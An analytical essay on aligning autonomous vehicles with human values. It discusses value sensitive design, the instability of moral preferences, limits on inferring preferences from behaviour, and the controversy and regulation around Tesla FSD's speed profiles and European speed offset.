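The problem was again a crossing. A car is 100 feet away, the speed limit is 25 miles per hour, and a pedestrian at the kerb has a 20 percent chance of stepping out. At the speed limit, the car would reach the crossing in about 2.7 seconds. If it brakes at once, it can stop gently, at about a fifth of the acceleration of gravity. If it waits one second to see what the pedestrian does, it has to brake at about a third of gravity, and after two seconds it needs an emergency stop at nearly four fifths. But in four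 cases out of five the pedestrian stays at the kerb, and a car that braked at once will have stopped unnecessarily.

The groups listed everyone the design might affect, aiming for at least 20 stakeholders, and wrote down goals and values for three to five of them. They then completed sentences of the form "[value 1] conflicts with [value 2] because …". For example, a pedestrian and a passenger both want to get where they are going, but each can go as fast as possible only by delaying the other. The workbook offered three ways to resolve such a conflict. A design can dissolve it by giving both people what they want, as a footbridge would. It can compromise by giving each of them part of what they want, as when the car slows early enough that it can still stop gently. Or it can make a trade-off, in which one of them loses.

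Millar and colleagues found that the groups listed far more stakeholders than they had before learning the method, and several participants wanted to use it at work. This evidence is encouraging but modest, because the groups had been told to make long lists, there was no comparison group, and nobody measured whether the cars they sketched would treat pedestrians better.

### Designing around conflicts

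In *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (2025), Rakow, Collenette and colleagues think value sensitive design lacks a formal way to handle conflicts that change with the situation. They represent values as goals and describe each road user by their goals, beliefs and available actions. A conflict arises when, given what a road user believes, no available action is clearly best for achieving their goals. Some conflicts exist only because of mistaken beliefs, as when two drivers meet where the road narrows and each wrongly expects the other to push ahead.

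The proposed method for eliciting values starts with rough, cautious guesses about what people value. Designers build a simple model of how the car and other road users interact, use a computer to search it for conflicts, show the results to the people concerned, and correct the model. They repeat this until people recognise their own concerns in it. For overtaking, the designers start with a car that gives little weight to a cyclist's comfort, so that the search finds passes that are legal but unpleasant. Cyclists who are shown the same pass on a wet road or in the dark might say that spray and noise bother them, as well as how close the car comes. Since designers can't foresee everything, the car also keeps logs, and designers can return to the model when a cyclist complains.

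Once the designers know about a conflict, they can remove it by giving the car sensors that recognise when a cyclist is uncomfortable, by disabling close passes, or by letting the journey take longer. Knowing what cyclists want therefore doesn't commit the designers to one solution, and disabling close passes requires no estimate of *w*.

Priorities also shift with circumstances. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), the team's summary for general readers, gives the example of a passenger going to an important meeting, who cares more about punctuality than fuel. On a leisure trip, fuel may matter more. Engineers already define a car's operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather and speeds in which it can drive safely. Rakow and colleagues would add a ranking of values for each domain and rules for when the car must hand a decision to someone else.

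The worked example is a highway trip in which the car may freely trade lower emissions, a shorter journey and smoother traffic against one another. It can enter this mode only if it doesn't plan to leave the highway in the next 60 seconds. The driver has accepted up to 20 percent more travel time, so an hour's drive may take 72 minutes. If the car calculates an 85 percent probability that the trip will exceed that limit, it prompts the driver to decide what to do. If it calculates a 70 percent probability that it must leave the highway within 30 seconds, it hands over control.

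Thirty seconds looks too short, since distracted people needed up to 40 in the experiments Lin cites. But the team's design allows for a driver who doesn't respond. The car works out the last moment when an answer would still be useful, and prepares a fallback manoeuvre. A driverless taxi would need a remote operator instead, since its passenger may not know how to drive.

The team acknowledges that it has not settled the larger question of how often a car may disregard a value before it counts as misaligned. One suggestion is a quota, such as putting the environment ahead of efficiency for more than half the distance travelled. That might work for emissions, which add up over a trip, but it would be a poor rule for passing cyclists, because a car could meet it by giving only 51 percent of them enough room. The design is still a proposal, with an outline of the software but no car running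 it.

### Adding formal verification

In *Designing AI for Explainability and Verifiability*, Umbrello and Yampolskiy (2021) propose combining value sensitive design with formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a model of a system meets a stated requirement. The requirements would come from stakeholders' values, and verification would check that the car's decision-making respects them.

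They turn values into requirements using a hierarchy from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, in which the designer derives norms from a value and technical requirements from the norms. They apply the hierarchy to transparency, which helps investigators trace the cause of a crash but can expose a passenger's driving habits. They conclude that designers should treat transparency as a means to other values, such as safety and trust, and limit it where it would damage privacy.

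The car's high-level decisions would come from a belief-desire-intention agent, a program that separately records what it takes to be true, what it is trying to achieve and what it is doing to achieve it. Behind a cyclist, it might believe that the gap is 1.2 metres, desire to reach the station, and intend to wait. Other software handles the steering and braking. Because the reasons for a decision are explicit, a verifier could check a requirement such as "never intend to overtake unless you believe there are 1.5 metres of clearance". Researchers have used related techniques on platoons, which are convoys of automated vehicles that follow a leader.

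The proof would cover only the decision-making code. If the sensors report a gap of 1.5 metres when it is really 1.2, the agent satisfies the requirement but the car still passes too close to the cyclist. Umbrello and Yampolskiy acknowledge this limit, and also that an agent with such a rigid structure can't learn from experience, the ability that attracts car companies to machine learning. Their plan would suit a car whose software keeps its decisions separate from its controls, but it would be hard to apply to a single neural network like Tesla's, which has no list of beliefs and intentions to inspect. They leave open whether their approach can be reconciled with machine learning, and they haven't built a car to test it.

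### Whether a list of values can settle anything

One participant in the crossing workshop complained that "there was no logical process to narrow down the stakeholders". The groups had to choose three to five from a long list, and they worried that their own morals or biases were influencing their choices. The same difficulty arises when values conflict, since people who agree that safety, legality and mobility matter can still want very different cars.

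Millar and colleagues reply that they withheld guidance on purpose. They wanted the groups to look past the obvious stakeholders, and they think engineers benefit from practice in making uncomfortable decisions that they can justify. That is a good reason to run a workshop this way, but a weaker defence of using the method to design a car for sale, because engineers can't learn from practice in choosing whether the car should delay its passenger by two seconds or ten for a pedestrian's safety.

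The method traditionally defines a value as whatever people consider important in life. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits thinks this definition risks treating mere preferences as moral values, and Kim and colleagues made a similar complaint about the Moral Machine. In a 2019 book, Friedman and David Hendry commit the method to at least three universal values: human wellbeing, justice and dignity. These would rule out a car that gave less weight to an ethnic minority, no matter how many people wanted one. They wouldn't settle whether *w* should be 4 or 20, since a reasonable person could defend either as just.

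Value sensitive design does include one technique for narrowing the options, called value dams and flows. Designers first discard any option to which even a small share of stakeholders strongly objects, then favour those remaining options that many people like. In the overtaking example, this would give cyclists some protection against being outvoted by drivers. Suppose the designers consult 100 people, including eight cyclists, who all strongly object to the car squeezing past. If objections from 5 percent are enough to rule out an option, the designers discard the close pass, and the group can choose between waiting for a gap and staying behind. If the threshold is 10 percent, the close pass stays on the list. The designers set the threshold and decide how many cyclists to invite.

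## Whether users have stable values that designers can find

If four of the eight cyclists in that group of 100 felt differently a week later, strong objections would fall below the 5 percent threshold and the close pass would return to the list. Designers who rely on a knob, comparisons between drives or a national vote run the same risk, because they build one day's answer into a car that will drive for years.

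### How the wording changes the answer

The Moral Machine made every visitor choose which of two groups should die. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this hid a third view, that the car should ignore what kind of people are in each group. They surveyed 2,352 people, in samples that roughly matched the American and British populations, about one feature at a time. Of these, 1,129 had to choose, for instance, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The other 1,223 could also say that the car should treat men and women equally. Among those who had to choose, 87.7 percent saved the women, much as the Moral Machine's visitors had. Among those who could choose equal treatment, 97.9 percent did.

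In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues object that the first two options in the survey questions use the word "kill" but the third does not. Treating children and elderly people equally, for example, could also be described as killing them indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had partly allowed for this with a second survey of 843 Americans, in which the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8 percent) and social status (84.7 percent). But on half the questions, the share choosing equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, and 53.1 percent now wanted the car to spare people who obey the law over people who break it.

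The Moral Machine team also had unpublished data on the question. After their thirteen dilemmas, visitors could set a slider for each factor, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the most common position was the midpoint for gender, fitness and status, but not for age, where answers leaned clearly towards saving the young. Yet in Bigman and Gray's first survey, about 80 percent of the people who were given the option of equal treatment wanted cars to ignore age. The sliders may have exaggerated the preference for the young, since each one started at a position that software had estimated from the visitor's dilemma answers.

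Both methods therefore suggest that people don't want cars to consider gender, fitness or status, so a designer could rely on that with some confidence. The methods contradict each other on age, and a designer who used only one wouldn't discover the disagreement. Awad and colleagues accept that people may have "fragmented, inconsistent preferences that have yet to be solidified".

How the question is posed also affects people's choices. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* reports seven studies with more than ten thousand decisions. The less time people had, the more often they sacrificed the passenger rather than the pedestrian. They also tended to save whichever of the two the researchers had prompted them to identify with. An owner who sets a knob in her driveway is always in the passenger's position, so her setting may depend partly on that perspective.

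### The same question a week later

A stricter test of whether people's values are stable is to ask them the same question twice, because stable values can still lead to different answers to different questions. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) did this with six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and hid six repeated pairs among dozens of others. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the kidney study with far more people.

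| Study | People analysed | Sessions | How often answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong | 288 | 2, about a week apart | 14% switched sides (8–20%, depending on the dilemma) |
| Boerstler and colleagues, first study | 19 | Up to 10 in two weeks | 10% on the one pair that clearly divided people |
| Boerstler and colleagues, second study | 52 | Up to 10 in two weeks | 12–14% on three divisive pairs, 1% or less on three easy ones |
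| Keswani and colleagues | 404 | 3 to 5 in up to two weeks | 6–20%, depending on the pair |

The first figure is the share of people who switched between approving and disapproving from one session to the other. The kidney figures are the share of answers that differed from the one the same person gave most often. Someone who departs from her usual answer 14 percent of the time will contradict herself in about 24 percent of pairs of sessions (2 × 0.86 × 0.14), so the kidney answers are less stable than they look in the table. The true rates of inconsistency may be higher still, because many people dropped out of the kidney studies and those who stayed were probably more conscientious than average.

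Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people's answers changed. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, people took longer when they departed from their usual answer. For one pair of patients, they averaged 13.7 seconds when they did so and 9.1 seconds when they didn't. Their answers varied most when the two patients had nearly equal priority by their own standards, which the team estimated from all of each person's choices.

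People who change their answers in close cases may have stable values and simply be indifferent between the two patients. But Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients aren't indifferent. The cyclist isn't either. For a user whose *w* is exactly 2.25, squeezing past and waiting for a gap have the same total cost, so she might squeeze past on Monday and wait on Tuesday, even though squeezing past puts the cyclist at five times the risk.

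People could also have changed their minds for good reasons. To look for signs of this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought back 241 participants for a third session. A considered change of mind should last, but people who had switched sides once were more likely to switch again. About 16 percent said they had changed their minds after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it, and those people accounted for less than a fifth of the switches. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong add that some of the instability may be measurement error, since people may not take an imaginary trolley dilemma as seriously as a real decision.

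If a person's answers vary this much, a car that learns from them may learn little about her in particular. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person made the same prediction for about 80 percent of pairs, compared with 73 percent for models of two different people. This comparison understates how much more people resemble their past selves than strangers, because the models of different people used data from all sessions, while each model of the same person used only one session and was therefore less accurate. Even for a simulated participant who always followed a fixed rule, models from different sessions made the same prediction for only 89 percent of pairs.

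In the larger study, Keswani and colleagues trained models to predict each participant's choices, and the error rate was about 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Predictions for the least stable group also tended to be worse the longer after training they were made. Other participants gradually based their choices on fewer facts about the patients. They may have been getting tired, in which case a designer should trust their early answers, or they may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case the late answers are better. The choices look the same either way, so even with a complete record, a designer might not know which ones to follow.

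None of these studies asked about driving, and Boerstler and colleagues warn that choices about autonomous vehicles might turn out differently. But people probably wouldn't give steadier answers about a risk of five in a billion, which is very hard to imagine, than about two patients described in plain terms.

### Whether crash dilemmas are the right questions

Stable answers to crash dilemmas would be of little use if the dilemmas misdescribe what a car does, as Roff (2018) argues in *The folly of trolleys*. The person in a dilemma makes one choice and knows exactly what will follow, whereas a car makes a long series of small choices from incomplete sensor data and revises its estimates after each one. Roff expects cars to use partially observable Markov decision processes, as Thornton's controller for the hidden crossing does. Such a car decides, for example, whether to slow down a little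 now because someone may be standing behind a van, rather than whether to kill one person or five.

Roff adds that a learning car would need hundreds or thousands of practice runs at each dilemma, with somebody marking the right answer, and people don't agree on what that is. Roff thinks the important moral decisions are what the car's objective function rewards and how it trades one goal against another, such as saving energy against keeping passengers comfortable.

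Roff also doubts that people's intuitions would provide reliable data, because people don't handle probabilities the way these planners do. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer $1 million for certain to an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. If they were multiplying each prize's value by its probability, the first choice would imply that they valued the 11 percent chance of $1 million more, which contradicts the second choice. A planner that multiplies risk by a fixed *w* can't reproduce that pattern. If people think about the risk to a cyclist in the same way, they have no single *w* for designers to find.

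Roff quotes Patrick Lin, who defends dilemmas as controlled experiments. A dilemma "isolates and stress-tests a couple of assumptions", such as whether numbers matter and whether killing is worse than letting die. A realistic scene would vary many things at once, and nobody could tell which one had changed a person's answer. *How does the method change what we measure?*, which compares virtual reality with written surveys for traffic dilemmas, makes a more modest defence of such studies. It argues that they can show where people's intuitions conflict with the law or with moral theories and can supply first estimates for formal models, though it doesn't treat them as a blueprint for cars.

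Lin's defence works for some of what a planner needs. If a car has to compare a small risk to five people with a larger risk to one, it matters whether people think five deaths are worse than one, and a dilemma can show that. But dilemmas, like the knob, weigh lives only against other lives, so the answers can't show how much time a passenger would give up for a cyclist's safety. Designers need to ask about ordinary driving to learn that. *Goodness behind a wheel* comes closer to this by studying moral judgement in realistic traffic simulations.

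### What people's driving adds

A designer who distrusts surveys can watch what people do instead, but the two kinds of evidence can differ widely. Most of the 15 students studied by Basu and colleagues failed to recognise their own driving. The team scored how defensively each student drove, using measures such as the distance to the car in front and the speed in turns. The students later rated the four simulated cars for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The style they preferred was usually close to the one they thought was theirs (a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match), but the one they thought was theirs matched their actual driving only loosely (0.40).

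Three reasonable methods would therefore have given the same student different cars. If designers had asked her what she wanted, she would probably have said a car that drives like her. A car that copied her driving would often have been more aggressive than she liked, and one based on her ratings as a passenger would have been more defensive.

That last difference is statistically significant overall (p = 0.012), but the evidence for it is weaker than this result suggests. The calculation treats about 60 choices as independent when they came from only 15 people. The difference was clear in only two of the four traffic situations, and in another the students on average preferred a style slightly more aggressive than their own.

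The students' preferences also depended on the situation, but their values may still have been stable. In Creighton (2019), *How Can AI Systems Understand Human Values?*, the researcher Kaj Sotala gives the example of someone who always takes the longer route to save money, unless she is having a heart attack and needs to get to an emergency room. Her values are the same on both trips. A record of her routes alone would show that she prefers to save money but not why, so software couldn't use it to predict the exception.

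### Why behaviour alone can't separate wishes from mistakes

Suppose a driver drives at 80 km/h in a 70 zone every day. She may know her speed and value her time, or she may value safety and want to drive at 70 but misjudge her speed. A car that serves her should drive at 80 in the first case and at 70 in the second, but designers can't tell from her driving alone which case applies.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is completely general. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes all her skills, habits and mistakes. Software can observe only her actions and has to infer both parts from them. This is like being told that two numbers add up to 80 and having to work out the first.

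| What she wants | How she turns it into driving | What she does | What a car that served her would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| To save time by doing 80 | Judges her speed correctly | 80 | 80 |
| To be safe by doing 70 | Thinks she is doing 70 when she is doing 80 | 80 | 70 |
| Nothing in particular | Does 80 whatever she wants | 80 | Anything |
| To be as far from 80 as possible | Always picks the worst option for herself | 80 | Stand still |

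The theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. The proof only needs a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants, as in the third row. More observation doesn't help, because the result holds even if the software knows what she would do in every possible situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists usually do, doesn't work here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The third row is about as short as an explanation can be, since it describes her behaviour and adds only that she wants nothing. Reversing both her wishes and her planner turns the first row into the fourth and adds almost nothing to the program. They prove the results about these absurd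 accounts for any reasonable programming language. They also conjecture, with supporting arguments, that a realistic account is longer because it has to specify which mistakes she makes, how large they are and when she makes them.

The paper cites a result that, without further assumptions, the car's loss could be at least half the worst possible, whatever it does. Suppose the car has only two speeds, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to the user. The wrong choice could leave her 2 worse off than the right one. The car's safest policy is to toss a coin, which could still leave her 1 worse off on average.

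### Ways round the problem

Nobody seriously believes the last two rows of the table, and Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is "no reason for despair". People judge one another's mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Designers can give a car the same assumptions. Two of these assumptions, that people want something and that they don't consistently choose what is worst for them, are enough to rule out the absurd explanations.

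They leave the first two rows, which are the ones that matter. Preference learning usually then assumes that people make random errors, as the formula for comparing two drives does. But misjudging one's speed in the same direction every day isn't random. Suppose, with invented figures, that a driver who wants to do 80 does so on 80 percent of trips, and one who wants to do 70 but makes random errors does 80 on 20 percent of trips. Each trip at 80 is four times as likely with the first driver as with the second, so after five such trips, software that considers only these two possibilities will rate the first as 1,024 times as likely. Now add a driver who wants to do 70 but misjudges her speed, so she also does 80 on 80 percent of trips. The software can't distinguish her from the driver who wants to do 80, even after 5,000 trips.

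A different kind of evidence can help determine whether she misjudges her speed or wants to do 80, which 5,000 trips can't. Suppose the car displays her speed in large figures on the windscreen. A driver who had been misjudging it slows to 70 four times out of five, and one who wants to do 80 slows down one time in five. If she slows down, the probability that she had been misjudging her speed rises from 50 to 80 percent after a single trip. This still assumes that the display corrected a mistake. She might instead enjoy doing 80 and have slowed down only because the figures made her feel guilty. Most people would find a corrected mistake more plausible, but they'd be relying on their knowledge of human nature as well as on her driving.

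The car could also ask her why she speeds. Keswani and colleagues want researchers to collect people's reasons as well as their choices, because choices alone didn't reveal why people had changed their answers. An answer such as "I didn't realise I was going that fast" would be useful evidence but not conclusive, since the students in the simulator were often wrong about how they drove.

The method described earlier picks the question whose answer is hardest to predict. Close calls tell designers most about where a person draws the line, but Boerstler and colleagues found that they are also the questions she is most likely to answer differently on another day. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that designers who choose questions this way must carefully check the model's assumptions and how much people's answers vary. Designers can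 repeat the important questions on different days, though this tries the user's patience. They can also let her answer "I don't mind", and then have the car take the option that is safer for the cyclist.

### An experiment that would settle it

A useful experiment would combine what these studies did separately. Researchers would recruit about 200 regular users of driver assistance and estimate in three ways how each wants the car to overtake cyclists: from comparisons between recorded drives, from the person's own driving, and from their ratings as a passenger. Half the participants would see their speed and their distance from the cyclist on a display. Everyone would repeat the tests after one month and again after six.

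At the end, each person would take two rides without knowing which was which, one in a car with the settings from her own first session and one in a car with the average settings of all participants. She would then say which car she would rather use every day. The experiment would assume that a blind choice made months later is good evidence of what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that it needs some assumption of this kind.

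A study of 200 people would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a preference for one's own settings if 60 percent of users had it. If people chose their own settings no more often than the average ones, there would be little reason to personalise how a car overtakes rather than use one common setting. If they preferred settings based on their ratings but not those based on their driving, designers should stop copying how people drive. If the people with the display drove more slowly than the others but gave the same ratings when riding as passengers, much of the speeding was probably a mistake.

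## How far a user's wishes may override other people's safety

Even if designers knew exactly how fast a driver wanted to go, they would still have to decide whether her car should go that fast, because people outside it bear part of the risk. This question has arisen in practice with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, overtakes and chooses its speed while the driver watches. For several years, owners have been able to pick how assertively it drives. An early "assertive" profile let the car roll through stop signs, though it wasn't the default and the software had only about 60,000 testers. Tesla removed the rolling stops because of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, as Not Tesla App's *Tesla FSD Beta* reports, but speeding has proved much harder to remove.

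### From a speed cap to five profiles

Until late 2025, an American Tesla owner could turn a scroll wheel to set the car's maximum speed, above or below the posted limit. An owner writing in Electrek (2026) recalls that a driver comfortable at 10 km/h over the limit could choose exactly that. Version 14 of the software, released in October 2025, replaced the number with five profiles called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. According to Teslarati's *Tesla's AI lead doubles down on FSD's speed strategy*, the profile also determines how often the car overtakes and changes lanes. An owner who wants ordinary lane changes but no speeding may therefore find no suitable profile.

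The technology columnist Larry Magid, in *Tesla's FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, describes trying four of the five profiles. Only Sloth kept to the limit. Chill went a couple of miles per hour over it, Standard went 5 to 10 over, and Hurry did 75 in a 65 zone. Magid also tested Standard by driving past a school during school hours, after checking that no children were about. The car passed at 30 miles per hour while its screen showed a limit of 20, so it hadn't misread the sign. The profiles also change from one update to the next. In January 2026, Teslarati recorded Mad Max, supposedly the fastest, doing 32 in a 35 zone while the traffic ahead pulled away.

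Tesla's engineers have explained why they dropped the cap. Phil Duan, quoted by Magid, wrote in 2024 that a set speed was left over from cruise control. Duan argued that the user should pick a destination and a style, and the software should find the appropriate speed. Under this approach, "almost all user inputs are considered errors". He later wrote that the maximum speed was still too complicated, so the team had deleted it. On August 3, 2026, Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy called the cap "an anti pattern", a programmer's term for a common solution that causes more trouble than it saves. He added that the company was working to learn users' "implied preferences" better.

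This argument has some merit, because the right speed depends on rain, bends and other traffic, and the owner in Electrek agrees that nobody wants a robot doing exactly 50 while everyone around it does 60. But a cap still lets the software go slower when conditions require it. It also lets a driver express a wish that her driving may not reveal, such as to avoid another fine she can't afford. Owners who replied to Elluswamy raised practical objections. One said Tesla's approach was fine as long as the company started paying the speeding tickets. Another, in Australia, said that incorrect speed zones were the main reason for taking over from the software.

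Learning implied preferences also leaves out the people most at risk. Teslarati describes Tesla's goal as minimising disengagements, the moments when a driver takes over. A driver who finds 30 past a school too fast can brake, and the software can learn from that, but the children nearby have no way to correct the car. If the driver is happy at 30 and does nothing, that looks like approval. A car trained to avoid disengagements would therefore settle at a speed its users tolerate, and somebody would have to add the pedestrians' interests separately.

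### Who answers for the speed

Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* reports that NHTSA asked Tesla for more information about Mad Max mode almost as soon as the company released it. The agency had already opened an investigation that month into 2.9 million Teslas with FSD, and was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Tesla had reposted a message recommending Mad Max to people who were running late.

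Elon Musk had defended the idea in 2019, saying that the more aggressive modes carried a slight chance of a "fender bender" but not a serious accident, and that drivers in Los Angeles traffic would have to decide whether to accept that risk. Jalopnik concedes part of the point, since a driver who never pushes in heavy traffic keeps getting cut off. But a fender bender usually involves a second car, whose driver wasn't offered the choice. Speeding on a street where children walk is also a different risk from a low-speed merge that may dent a bumper. Mad Max covers both, so an owner who wants the assertive merging has to accept the speeding too.

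When NHTSA asked about Mad Max, it also said that the human behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws. TechRadar's *'I wasn't driving. I had Autopilot on'* (August 2026) reports that police in Parker, Colorado, took the same view after an officer stopped a driver for doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. The driver blamed the software. When the police released the video, they commented that driver assistance technology does not replace the driver.

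Fining the driver was reasonable when drivers set the speed themselves, since someone who set 64 had chosen to speed and could hardly complain. Tesla now decides how far above the limit the Standard profile goes, and can change it in an update. The owner can switch to the Sloth profile or take over, but otherwise she pays the fine for a speed that Tesla picked. The manufacturer of an Ethical Knob with illegal settings would share the liability with its user, whereas a speeding ticket puts all of it on the driver.

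### The European speed offset

Tesla doesn't offer the five profiles in Europe. It offers two functions instead, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2026). Contextual Max Speed adjusts the car's speed to the flow of traffic, and Speed Offset lets the driver choose a margin above the legal limit. Until November 2026, that margin could be as high as 50 percent.

The table shows what such a margin can do in a 30 km/h zone. The figures are for a car that takes one second to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. A child steps out 13.3 metres ahead, which is just far enough for a car at the speed limit to stop.

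| Offset | Speed | Time to drive 1 km | Distance needed to stop | Speed on reaching the child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 km/h | 120 seconds | 13.3 m | 0 |
| 10% | 33 km/h | 109 seconds | 15.2 m | 18 km/h |
| 50% | 45 km/h | 80 seconds | 23.7 m | 43 km/h |

At the old maximum, the driver saves 40 seconds per kilometre, and the car has barely begun to brake when it hits the child. Even at 10 percent the car can't stop in time, though the collision is far less violent. Software may react in less than one second, which would help at every speed, but the faster car would still need more room to stop.

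In a letter of April 30, 2026, Sweden's transport administration recommended voting against EU-wide approval unless Tesla removed the ability to exceed speed limits. It argued that letting automated systems systematically exceed limits would undermine both the law and the safety benefits of automation. In September, the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety organisation, published a position paper, *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), which calls on the Commission and member states to reject both functions.

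*Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits* (Sinkewicz, 2026), from the same month, reports on tests by a Belgian road safety group. The system exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones tested around Brussels and attempted to pass cyclists where passing was illegal. Earlier official tests had gone better. A letter approving the system in Flanders, reproduced in Tesla Oracle's *Belgium approves Tesla FSD*, describes its responses to traffic as predominantly defensive, cautious and anticipatory. Both findings can be true, because a car can react carefully to everyone it detects and still drive too fast. A regulator that looks mainly at how the car responds to other road users could therefore miss how often it breaks the law.

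### Tesla's evidence for exceeding the limit

Tesla makes its case to European regulators in a dashboard called *Article 39*, after the provision that lets the EU approve new technology that doesn't fit existing rules. The company asks for five exemptions, one of which would let the car exceed the detected speed limit to match surrounding traffic.

Tesla took 708 random samples from its European engineering cars in which the software had raised its maximum speed above the detected limit and the car was exceeding that limit. It excluded slow traffic, which left 680 samples. In 668 of these (98 percent), the car was going no faster than the median speed of the vehicles around it. Tesla concludes that this function corrects for wrongly detected limits without causing excessive speeding.

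The samples don't distinguish between a car that rightly ignores a misread speed limit and one that breaks a real limit. Driving at 45 with the traffic would count as a success both when the car has misread a limit of 50 as 30, so that 45 is legal and sensible, and when the limit really is 30 and the car is speeding. Every sample also had to include another vehicle going in the same direction, so the study can't show what the car does on an empty street outside a school. The study covers the speed the software chooses by itself, not the margin a driver adds with Speed Offset.

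A broader defence is that a car driven by FSD may be safer than one driven by a person, even if it sometimes speeds. Tesla found that cars using FSD had 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road, than Teslas that people drove with active safety features on. The company warns that these are associations and may partly reflect when and where people choose to use FSD, since it couldn't control for weather, traffic density or time of day. Even if the software caused the whole difference, that would support allowing FSD but not the offset. Assessing the offset requires comparing FSD with and without it, and Tesla's fleet studies break the figures down by road type, period and who was driving, but not by speed setting.

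The dashboard also covers cyclists. On fixed routes in six European cities, safety drivers had to intervene in only 10 of 7,108 tests of yielding at a bike lane, which is a good record. But the Belgian testers complained about overtaking, which Tesla's summary of the results doesn't list separately.

### Where approval stands

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, provisionally approved the system in April 2026, after more than a year and a half of testing. RDW stresses that a car with FSD is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible. Denmark and Estonia gave much the same reason for accepting the Dutch approval despite the speeding. In their view, a driver who picks an illegal margin is breaking the law herself, as she would by speeding manually.

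Germany wanted further changes, and the Chinese news report *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (凤凰网, 2026) gives its two conditions as a new name for the system and a maximum speed offset of 10 percent. *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that the German transport minister came out for fast approval in October and that Tesla offered to rename the system. Tesla met both conditions, and RDW approved the lower cap on November 3, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). The offset now returns to zero each time the car starts, and the other speed functions are off by default. In Europe, the system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving. *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD* (San Vicente, 2026) adds that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel above 130 km/h.

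Member states had not voted by early December. The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the committee meeting had moved to December 15. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65 percent of the population, so Germany's support is especially valuable. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) says a vote on that date is possible but not certain. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* counts twelve countries that have recognised the Dutch approval, most recently Italy, but also cites a Commission letter saying that everyone involved still considers technical changes necessary. If the proposal fails, the national approvals lapse after six months. Musk expects clearance in December, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Expects Tesla FSD Approvals in the EU and China in December*.

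The reset to zero may matter as much as the lower cap. A driver who wants to go 10 percent over must now request that on every trip, so the choice is clearly hers. It is therefore fairer to hold her responsible than it is under the American profiles, but the reset does not protect people crossing the road.

### What the law lets a user choose

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) is the international rule for driver control assistance systems such as Tesla's. ETSC's *Briefing* explains that these systems can control steering and speed together but still count legally as help for a human driver. According to ETSC's *Car industry piling on the pressure*, manufacturers wanted drivers to be free to set any speed on any road when the regulation was being drafted. ETSC, which campaigns for road safety, wanted the systems to obey speed limits at all times, but the draft left out its proposal.

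In its requests for exemptions, Tesla asked for permission to let the software exceed a detected speed limit without the driver's input. It didn't ask for permission to apply a margin the driver selects, presumably because it thinks the rules already allow that. ETSC thinks they don't. The disagreement is partly about who is speeding when a person picks the margin and a machine applies it for the rest of the journey. EU law requires new cars to have a system that helps human drivers keep to the limit, but lets them override it or switch it off.

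The German government commission's 2017 ethics code goes further into whose life counts, though for a different kind of car. It forbids distinctions by age, sex or physical condition, and it forbids people who create the risks of traffic from sacrificing those who have no part in them. That seems to rule out an egoistic setting that kills a bystander to save the passenger. But Behavioral Scientist's *Your (Future) Car's Moral Compass* reports that the experts never fully agreed on this. They explained that the car should neither save its driver unconditionally nor put the driver last.

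Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires driverless cars to have accident-avoidance systems that aim to prevent and reduce harm, give human life the highest priority, and don't weigh lives by personal characteristics when danger to someone is unavoidable. A setting that favours women over men would clearly be illegal. It is less clear whether sitting inside the car is a personal characteristic. If it isn't, the wording leaves some room for a car that counts its passenger 1.5 times as much as a pedestrian, and a court would need another reason to forbid it.

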